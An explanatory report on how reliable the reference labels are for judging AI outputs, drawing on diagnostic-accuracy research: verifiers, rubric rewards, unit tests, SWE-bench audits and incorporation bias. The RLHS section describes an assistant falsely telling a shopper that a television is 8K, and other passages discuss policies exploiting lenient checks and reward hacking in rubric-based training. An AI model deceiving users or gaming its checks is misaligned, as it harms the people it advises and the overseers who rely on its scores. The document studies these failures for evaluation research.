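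MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, show how much this can matter with real patients. They reanalysed data from a New Delhi hospital on people with suspected tuberculosis outside the lungs. Each person had four tests, and different versions of the composite rule required one, two, three or four positive results.

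| Positive tests required | Lymph node tuberculosis: sensitivity / specificity | Tuberculous meningitis: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% / 83.9% | 95.0% / 88.3% |
| 2 | 97.1% / 99.6% | 64.4% / 98.8% |
| 3 | 81.8% / 100% | 44.4% / 100% |
| 4 | 26.4% / 100% | 17.8% / 100% |

Requiring two positive results works very well for lymph nodes but misses a third of the meningitis cases. Three of the four tests detect the bacterium itself, so a sample with few bacteria can test negative on all three. No error-free test was available, so these figures come from a latent class model and depend on its assumptions about how the tests' errors are related.

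Errors that the composite shares with the index test can still make the index test look too good, though adding an independent test to the composite helps with some of them. Suppose the index test tends to miss the same patients as culture. By the formulas in Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco's *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016), adding a test with a sensitivity of 70% under the "either" rule removes 70% of the covariance (a measure of how far two tests err together) among sick patients, because the added test catches most of those the other two missed. But if the added test has a specificity of 95%, it removes only 5% of the covariance among healthy patients, because the "either" rule keeps culture's false alarms.

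Schiller and colleagues conclude that an "either" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) attributes the problem to the composite's yes-or-no verdict, which discards the uncertainty that a soft label would keep.

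### Hybrid verifiers

A rule-based checker for mathematics almost never passes a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones because of how they are written. In one example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reference answer was $\pi/4$ and the checker rejected 45°, which is the same angle.

A *hybrid verifier* sends the answers that its rules reject to a language model and passes those that the model accepts. This is an "either" rule, because an answer passes if either check accepts it. The model can skip answers the rules have passed, since its output could not change the result. Naaktgeboren and colleagues mention the same shortcut for medical tests.

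Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference standard, after checking that they closely matched those of two human annotators. The hybrid combined a checker from the AI company Hugging Face with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. *Recall* is another name for sensitivity, and *precision* is the share of passed answers that are correct.

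| Dataset | Recall, rules only | Recall, hybrid | Precision, rules only | Precision, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 95.1% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 93.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| ORZ-Math | 95.3% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 87.7% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% |

The paper summarizes its results as a gain of about 3 points in recall with precision above 98%, which holds for the first three datasets. But on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset for the rules, precision fell by more than recall rose. In a separate test on rejected answers from that dataset, only 52% of those the small model accepted were correct. A second check by a model that other researchers had trained specifically to check answers avoided most of the loss in precision. With that model, recall on Skywork-OR1 reached 97.6% and precision was 98.0%.

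Precision also depends on how often the policy is right. A verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones has a precision of 96% if two thirds of the answers are correct, but only 59% if a tenth are. A developer training on very hard problems should therefore be more careful about adding a lenient second check.

The hybrid improved training. Huang and colleagues trained a policy on DeepScaleR with each verifier and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The policy trained with the rules alone scored 55.0, while the one trained with the hybrid scored 57.3 and took about 26% longer to train. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to choose the second check, because a policy in training can learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

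### A fixed rule for preference pairs

A composite rule can also produce preference labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge label answers to legal questions on four points: whether the answer attempted the question, whether the retrieved documents supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. If the documents contained the answer, a rule compared two responses on these points in order and preferred the one that did better on the first point where they differed. If the documents did not contain the answer, the rule preferred a response that declined to answer.

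Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. When they rebuilt the pairs using other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preference and 1.2% reversed.

The rule always puts support before correctness, so a wrong answer that the documents fully support beats a right answer with one unsupported side remark. A panel of lawyers would probably often choose the right answer. But the rule is easy to inspect, and a developer who disagrees with the order can change it and relabel every pair without using the judge again.

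### Rubrics as rewards

Some composite standards give the more reliable tests more weight. In one study of whether patients were taking their tuberculosis medicine, a positive urine test counted for two points. Hospital records, a witness who saw the patient take the tablets, and the patient's own report counted for one point each. Patients needed at least three points to be classified as taking the medicine.

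A *rubric reward* works in much the same way but keeps the score instead of applying a cut-off. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if an AI judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. This is the *explicit* version. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. That gives up some of the openness of a fixed rule so that the judge can weigh the criteria in context.

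One experiment used 3,500 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and 1,000 other HealthBench prompts to test it. All the rubric methods in this comparison were implicit.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
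| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the paper's main experiments, rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours models trained to satisfy them. A language model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as well as physicians did.

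The weights seem to matter less than one might expect. In another comparison, the score was 37.2% with labels for each criterion's importance, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric can fail because the judge applies a criterion wrongly, or because no criterion covers something important. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics can illustrate both. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The full correction would be 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. Suppose answer A carefully calculates 780 and recommends giving it all, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, without showing a calculation.

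| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Only the calculation | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood values | 0.3 | Yes | No |
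| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict judge gives A 38% and B 49%. A judge that accepts the calculation alone for the fourth criterion gives A 51%, so one lenient verdict is enough to rank A, the risky answer, above B.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of mistake is common. It compared AI judges with a panel of three stronger models. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly rejected 3.2%. Among 53,447 criteria wrongly credited during training, 36% were compound criteria that the response met only in part, like the fourth one above. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state. The rest were mostly loose matches, such as a related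 but different concept.

A better judge reduces these errors but can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. If answer B also recommended a harmful drug, it would still score 49%, because no criterion mentions other drugs. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a medical model before and after it was trained with rubrics and the better judge. The panel's models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

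A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for content a response should include, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of AI models, and the study compared its verdicts with those of human experts only on individual criteria, not on overall quality.

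Several 2026 papers propose repairs. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure for adding missing criteria. Under this procedure, a new criterion should get a minor weight or none if a response could meet it and still be wrong about the central question. In the bicarbonate rubric, that is true of the criteria for the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the interpretation. Lowering the weight of each to 0.3 would put B ahead by 68% to 32%, even with the lenient judge.

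*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it, which is the "both" rule again. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. This stops a response from making up for a serious error with extra detail in the same group, though it can still gain credit in other groups. As usual, the "both" rule also denies credit to some responses that deserve it. If a judge checks five criteria separately and recognises each one 95% of the time when a response meets it, a response that meets all five gets credit only 77% of the time.

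Neither repair can cover faults that nobody thought of. A developer can look for such faults by asking experts to compare a sample of responses without the rubric, then reading the cases where the experts prefer the response that the rubric scored lower.

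## When can a later outcome or a mechanical check settle the label?

A later outcome or a mechanical check can settle a label when it measures exactly what the label should record. If a question has one correct number as its answer, a program can compare the response with that number, and a panel of experts would add nothing. Most checks measure only something close to the target condition or sometimes give wrong results, so developers need to know the checks' error rates, just as they would for a human rater.

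### How outcomes settle a diagnosis

Doctors have several ways to find out what disease a patient had. They can take a biopsy, which is a piece of tissue that a pathologist examines under a microscope. During surgery, they can see an inflamed appendix. An autopsy can show which disease caused a patient's dementia. In clinical follow-up, doctors wait to see whether signs of the disease appear. If a scan for blood clots in the lungs is clear and no clot appears in the next three months, researchers usually count the scan as correct.

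Follow-up is often the only choice for patients who test negative, because few doctors would operate on someone who seems healthy. Expert panels use it too. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 21 of the 79 studies that described the panel's information included follow-up results. It has four well-known weaknesses:

- Researchers lose track of some patients. Suppose 100 patients in a study have a clot and the scan finds 90. Of the ten people with missed clots, six die at home or go to another hospital, and the researchers never hear about it. They count only four missed clots and report a sensitivity of 96% instead of 90%.
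- The disease can appear or clear up after the test. A breast tumour may start to grow a month after a clear mammogram, and if doctors find it within the year, the study may count it as one the mammogram missed. An infection that a test correctly detected may be gone before anyone checks. A shorter follow-up avoids some of these mistakes but gives slow diseases less time to appear.
- Treatment can change the outcome. Patients whose scan shows a clot receive blood thinners. If one of them stays well, either the treatment worked or there was never a clot.
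- The outcome may only stand in for the disease. A doctor might take recovery on antibiotics as evidence of strep throat, but most sore throats get better without treatment, so a child with a virus would usually recover too.

### Immediate checks and delayed outcomes

Some checks on AI outputs give a result as soon as the model has answered. These include answer keys, programs that check formal proofs, and unit tests, which run code on known inputs. Other outcomes take days or years to arrive, such as whether the maintainers of a software project merge a change into the official version, or whether a piece of advice works for the user.

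These delayed outcomes have the same weaknesses as clinical follow-up. Most users never report whether advice worked. Code that was right when the model wrote it can fail after an update to software it relies on. Whether a change was merged is also an imperfect measure of whether it was correct. A maintainer may repair a faulty change before merging it, which makes the original look better than it was, and maintainers also reject correct code because of its style or because their plans have changed.

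### Ratings before and after the consequences

Despite these weaknesses, a later outcome can reveal errors that raters can't see at the time. Suppose a user needs an 8K television and the shop doesn't sell any. One assistant tells the truth, and the user buys nothing. Another falsely claims that one of the shop's televisions is 8K, and the user buys it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores such results from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable one. If the price is the lowest and the user is 90% sure that the false claim is true, the purchase seems to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. That is more than the 0 for buying nothing, so the user prefers the second assistant. Once the television arrives without the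 feature, the purchase scores −1 and the preference label reverses.

An immediate rating of advice depends on the user's prediction of what will happen, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, Liang and colleagues try to remove this influence. After the user acts on the advice, a language model simulates the consequences, and the rater sees those consequences before giving feedback. The simulation can be wrong, but the developer can keep the assistant's claims out of it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues also used a language model instead of a human rater for all their training labels.

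They then tested the result on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
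|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants about equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no detectable correlation with the actual value of people's decisions.

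The experiment favoured hindsight because each scenario had one clear requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the researchers knew whether each product met it. Career advice, by contrast, takes years to produce an outcome, which also depends on much besides the advice. Even in the shop, people who bought nothing got no new information, so their second ratings could not show that an assistant had talked them out of a suitable product.

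### Answer keys

Mechanical checks avoid the wait for a later outcome, but they also make errors. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based mathematics checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were correct, but on average the checkers passed only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on the hardest mathematics dataset and below 60% on general science questions, where a checker may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match.

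As a model improves, a growing share of a checker's rejections are mistakes, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, it rejects 84 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, so 17% of its rejections are mistakes. If 900 are correct, it rejects 126 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so more than half are mistakes. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit from the paper *TinyV* in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers turned out to be correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers.

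In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined which forms of answer cause checkers to make mistakes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these has certainly made a mistake, so nobody has to judge the case. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, and a checker should reject those. With 43 kinds of rewrite and four checkers, this gave 307,420 verdicts. The table covers only the meaning-preserving rewrites that each checker is supposed to handle.

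| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, set to read mathematical typesetting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two versions disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Most of the failures were trivial. For the version that reads mathematical typesetting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a correct answer could fail because it ended with a full stop. The second checker never rejected an equivalent answer, but it sometimes crashed or ran out of time. Those cases resemble inconclusive medical tests, and Xin recommends reporting such cases separately because fixing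 a crash takes different work from fixing a wrong verdict.

The second checker also erred in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate of 16% on these answers hides that split.

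These percentages are not estimates of how often real answers fail, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. Without them, the text comparison accepted 87.8% and fell just behind the second checker, which accepted 88.3%. The large gap between the two Math-Verify settings remained.

### Formal proofs

In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the software verifies every step of a formal proof. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, this certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into an easy one or a true statement into a false one. The survey cites an audit of five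 Lean benchmarks that found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

An expert still has to check the translation of the statement into formal language, but one careful check is enough for any number of attempted proofs. This takes much less work than reading every proof, and it makes formal proof the strongest of the immediate checks.

### Judging models

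A language model that compares an answer with the reference can match 180 minutes to 3 hours, but it often accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The language model was therefore the worse checker on these problems, with a J of 0.50 compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

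Some judging models are much better than that. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. A general model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 21% of all the answers it accepted were wrong. A smaller model that other researchers had trained to check answers accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 10% of all the answers it accepted were wrong.

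Judging models can also lean towards rejection. The survey mentions one reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A developer should therefore measure both error rates for each judge, because the type of judge doesn't reliably predict which rate will be higher.

### Unit tests

Unit tests that mislabel a program usually accept a wrong one, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program should do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 per exercise. A small language model wrote programs for the exercises, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

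Zhang checked 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in training by passing the original tests but then failed the extra ones, and found that only 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that the exercise had ruled out or a requirement to follow one particular convention. The first version of the audit had put the share of wrong programs at 69%, and it fell as Zhang identified more of these faults. With two other language models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

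A program has to pass every test, so adding tests works like the "both" rule. It can't make more wrong programs pass, but it can make correct ones fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured this trade-off on 257 programming problems. Extra tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, but on 134 of the problems, more of the correct programs failed too.

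When language models write the tests, the main problem can be that the tests are too strict. *Veritas* (2026) had several AI systems write checks for 33 command-line tasks. The checks accepted only 30% to 52% of the solutions that the official tests accept. These rates are low partly because some systems failed to produce a working check, and the study counted a missing verdict as wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified

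The best-documented case of tests as a reference standard is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the project's code, and must write a *patch*, a code change that fixes the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from a larger set that contained many unfair tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers screened the problems, with three reviewing each one.

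This careful screening left many faults in place. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem asked for a diagram tool to show type information. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a solution that used any other name failed.
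- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to have flaws, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed problems among the 138 are already 16% of the full 500, more than the 5% to 10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If those 82 can't be solved from their descriptions alone, a model that has only the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best models were already at 80.9%.

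Some models passed such tests anyway because the problems and their fixes are public and had ended up in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details of the original fixes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability and stopped reporting the scores.

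The tests also accept wrong patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for about half of the problems. These rejected 20% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading AI systems, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The true drop may be smaller, since stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) suggests one reason wrong patches pass. Among patches that passed the developers' tests but were certainly wrong, 36% were wrong because of faulty additional changes, which tests written for the original fix may not cover.

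Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they are too weak, and withdraws the recommendation. Many of these tests come from the original patches, whose developers wrote them to check one particular solution, not to recognise every correct one.

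### What the maintainers would accept

The people who run a project, its maintainers, can also judge a patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

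If the human patches were all good, a good patch has a 68% chance of acceptance. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a specificity of 100%, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of the bad patches, the corrected rate would be 46%. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points.

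After this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards for style and quality. Passing this last group was an error if the label's target condition is "the project would want this patch", but may have been correct if it is "this patch works".

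METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which focused on problems that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject any valid solution, while METR checked only whether they had wrongly rejected the patches under review.

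Waiting for real maintainers to decide is too slow for most training, so some developers turn maintainers' standards into an immediate check. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks, with criteria that more than 20 maintainers helped to set. A solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, and says it put about 40 hours of work into each task. Such a check is faster and more consistent than a maintainer's real decision, but less authoritative.

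### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key covers only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck. Suppose a model correctly solves 60% of multiple-choice questions and picks at random from four options on the rest. On average, it will get 70% right, and one in seven of its right answers will be a lucky guess.

A model can also reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning when the question isn't multiple choice. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that set up a wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and then wrote the correct answer, 73, without deriving it. In another case, a problem asked for the sum of two numbers. The model found the wrong pair but still got the correct sum, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) examined flawed solutions to olympiad problems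 and found that most of the flaws were logical fallacies or guesses.

Many reasoning errors are harmless, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analysed 24 solutions that contained an error but ended with the right answer. In eight, the model had corrected the error or made it while trying out an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for the answer. With so few cases, these proportions are rough.

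A right answer reached by an invalid argument may be good enough for a user who only needs the number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. A developer may also worry that the same reasoning will fail on the next problem. If the target condition is sound reasoning, a checker that passes such an answer has produced a false positive, and a better answer key won't prevent this. Someone has to read the reasoning, or the model has to write it as a formal proof that a checker can verify.

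### Questions that no outcome can settle

For some kinds of quality, no single outcome can settle the label, however long a developer waits. Good advice can turn out badly by chance. Advice to insure a house may have been right even if the house never burns down and the premiums are lost. Looking at many cases can help. If an assistant gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen, although no single event can show whether the 70% was right.

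In other cases the relevant outcome never occurs. A user who takes one of two jobs won't find out how the other would have gone, so even if they're happy, they can't confirm that the advice was the best available. Some outcomes would also be unethical to collect, as when a developer would have to let patients follow dangerous medical advice to see what happens.

Labels for matters of taste and value, such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, rely on opinion. Medicine also relies on opinion when it has no decisive test. Psychiatric disorders accounted for 30 of the 81 panel studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, more than any other area. Half of those 30 were about dementia, where an autopsy can often identify the disease but comes too late to help the patient.

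Many answers raise some questions that a later outcome or a mechanical check can settle and others that need human judgment. If a model summarises a political dispute, a program can check that each quotation appears in the source, but people have to judge whether the summary is fair to both sides.

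## What happens when the model being judged helps to produce the labels?

Checking a suggested label seems easier than judging a case from scratch, so developers often have a model propose each label and ask a person to approve or change it. If they then use the approved labels to measure the same model, some of its mistakes will count as correct. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*, the error that arises when the result of the index test helps to decide the reference verdict.

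### Using a result and knowing it

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty shunt in children. A shunt is a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate on the shunt, and they had looked at those same X-rays and scans before deciding. If a misleading scan persuaded a surgeon to operate, the study would count the scan as correct.

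A related problem, *review bias*, occurs when the person reading the reference test knows the index result, even though that result is not supposed to be part of the evidence. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, for finding blood clots. The study did not indicate that the doctors read the X-rays without knowing the ultrasound results. A doctor who knows that the ultrasound was positive may search the X-ray more closely and interpret a faint shadow as a clot.

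The bias can also occur in reverse, when the person reading the index test already knows the reference diagnosis. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) calls this *test review bias* and the first kind *diagnostic review bias*. An AI judge under test would have test review bias if its prompt included the human verdict.

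In AI labelling, incorporation bias is often hard to distinguish from diagnostic review bias. If raters can see the model's verdict, a developer can't easily tell whether they used it as evidence or were influenced by it without noticing. Both biases usually make the model look more accurate than it is.

### What medical studies have measured

Two large reviews tried to measure these effects by comparing studies that had a design flaw with studies that didn't. They summarised each test's accuracy by its *diagnostic odds ratio*:

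$$\text{DOR} = \frac{Se}{1-Se} \times \frac{Sp}{1-Sp}$$

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of $4 \times 4 = 16$. If studies with a flaw report odds ratios 1.3 times as high as those without it, this test would seem to have an odds ratio of 20.8, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 82%.

The first review, *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999), covers 218 test evaluations. The second, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006), covers 487 studies. The last column of the table converts their results for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

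| Flaw | Review | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | How an 80% test would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the reference test knew the index result | Lijmer and colleagues | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 82% (80–85%) |
| Readers of one or both tests not blinded | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) | 81% (78–83%) |
| Index result formed part of the reference standard | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | 83% (77–87%) |

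The estimates all suggest inflated accuracy, but they are too uncertain to show how large the effect is. Lijmer and colleagues did not study incorporation. Rutjes and colleagues found only 24 studies with incorporation, and their method may have counted a few of those only because the studies didn't report whether it occurred. Their figure for blinding is also hard to interpret, because it combines studies in which different people lacked blinding, and 216 of the 487 studies did not report whether anyone was blinded.

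*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence for several biases, but incorporation bias and review bias are not among them. Rutjes and colleagues warn that a flaw with no clear average effect can still matter in a particular study. This seems especially likely for these two biases, because knowing the index result can hardly change the reading of a laboratory instrument but could easily change a doctor's overall impression of a patient.

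### When raters accept suggestions

A simple example shows how large the effect can be for AI labels. Suppose a model picks the better response in 70% of pairs and raters do so in 80%, with independent errors. The model and the raters are both right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on 62%.

Now suppose the raters see the model's choice and adopt it without thinking on 40% of pairs, chosen at random. They agree with the model on all of those and on 62% of the rest, so overall agreement rises to 77%. Label accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, because the raters have replaced some of their own judgments with those of a model that is right 70% of the time.

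A developer who knew that these raters are normally right 80% of the time might try to correct the measured agreement for their errors. If the agreement is 62%, the earlier formula for pairs gives 70%, which is the model's true accuracy. If the agreement is 77%, the formula gives 95%.

The suggestions also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model is right on 75% of pairs and its errors are independent of the raters' and the first model's. Against the raters' own labels, the rival scores 65% and the first model 62%, which is the right order. Against the labels made with suggestions, the order reverses: the rival scores 63% and the first model 77%.

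If the model is better than the raters, however, adopting its suggestions improves the labels:

| | Model right on 70% | Model right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without suggestions | 62% | 74% |
| Agreement with suggestions | 77% | 84% |
| Label accuracy without suggestions | 80% | 80% |
| Label accuracy with suggestions | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rises in both columns, so a developer who sees only that it has risen can't tell whether the labels got better or worse.

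### An experiment with 410 annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggestions affect real annotators. Their main dataset had 200 quotes from group conversations in New York City about Covid and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 tags applied to each quote, such as "Family & Friends" for people whose relatives had influenced their decision. Five people annotated each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

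A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4:

- One group saw a list under the quote, headed "Suggested tags".
- Another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI.
- For the third, the interface had already highlighted the suggested tags.

The researchers repeated the first of these conditions with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on a second set of conversations from Boston. In total, 410 people made over 7,000 annotations.

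The suggestions had a large effect. The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

| Annotators required | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list of suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

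The increase varied between tags. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For discussion of the future after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81, probably because GPT-4 and the annotators already agreed on what the tag meant.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators in the control group took an average of 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 91 seconds in the groups that saw suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question those groups answered about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers, but did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

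### Help or bias?

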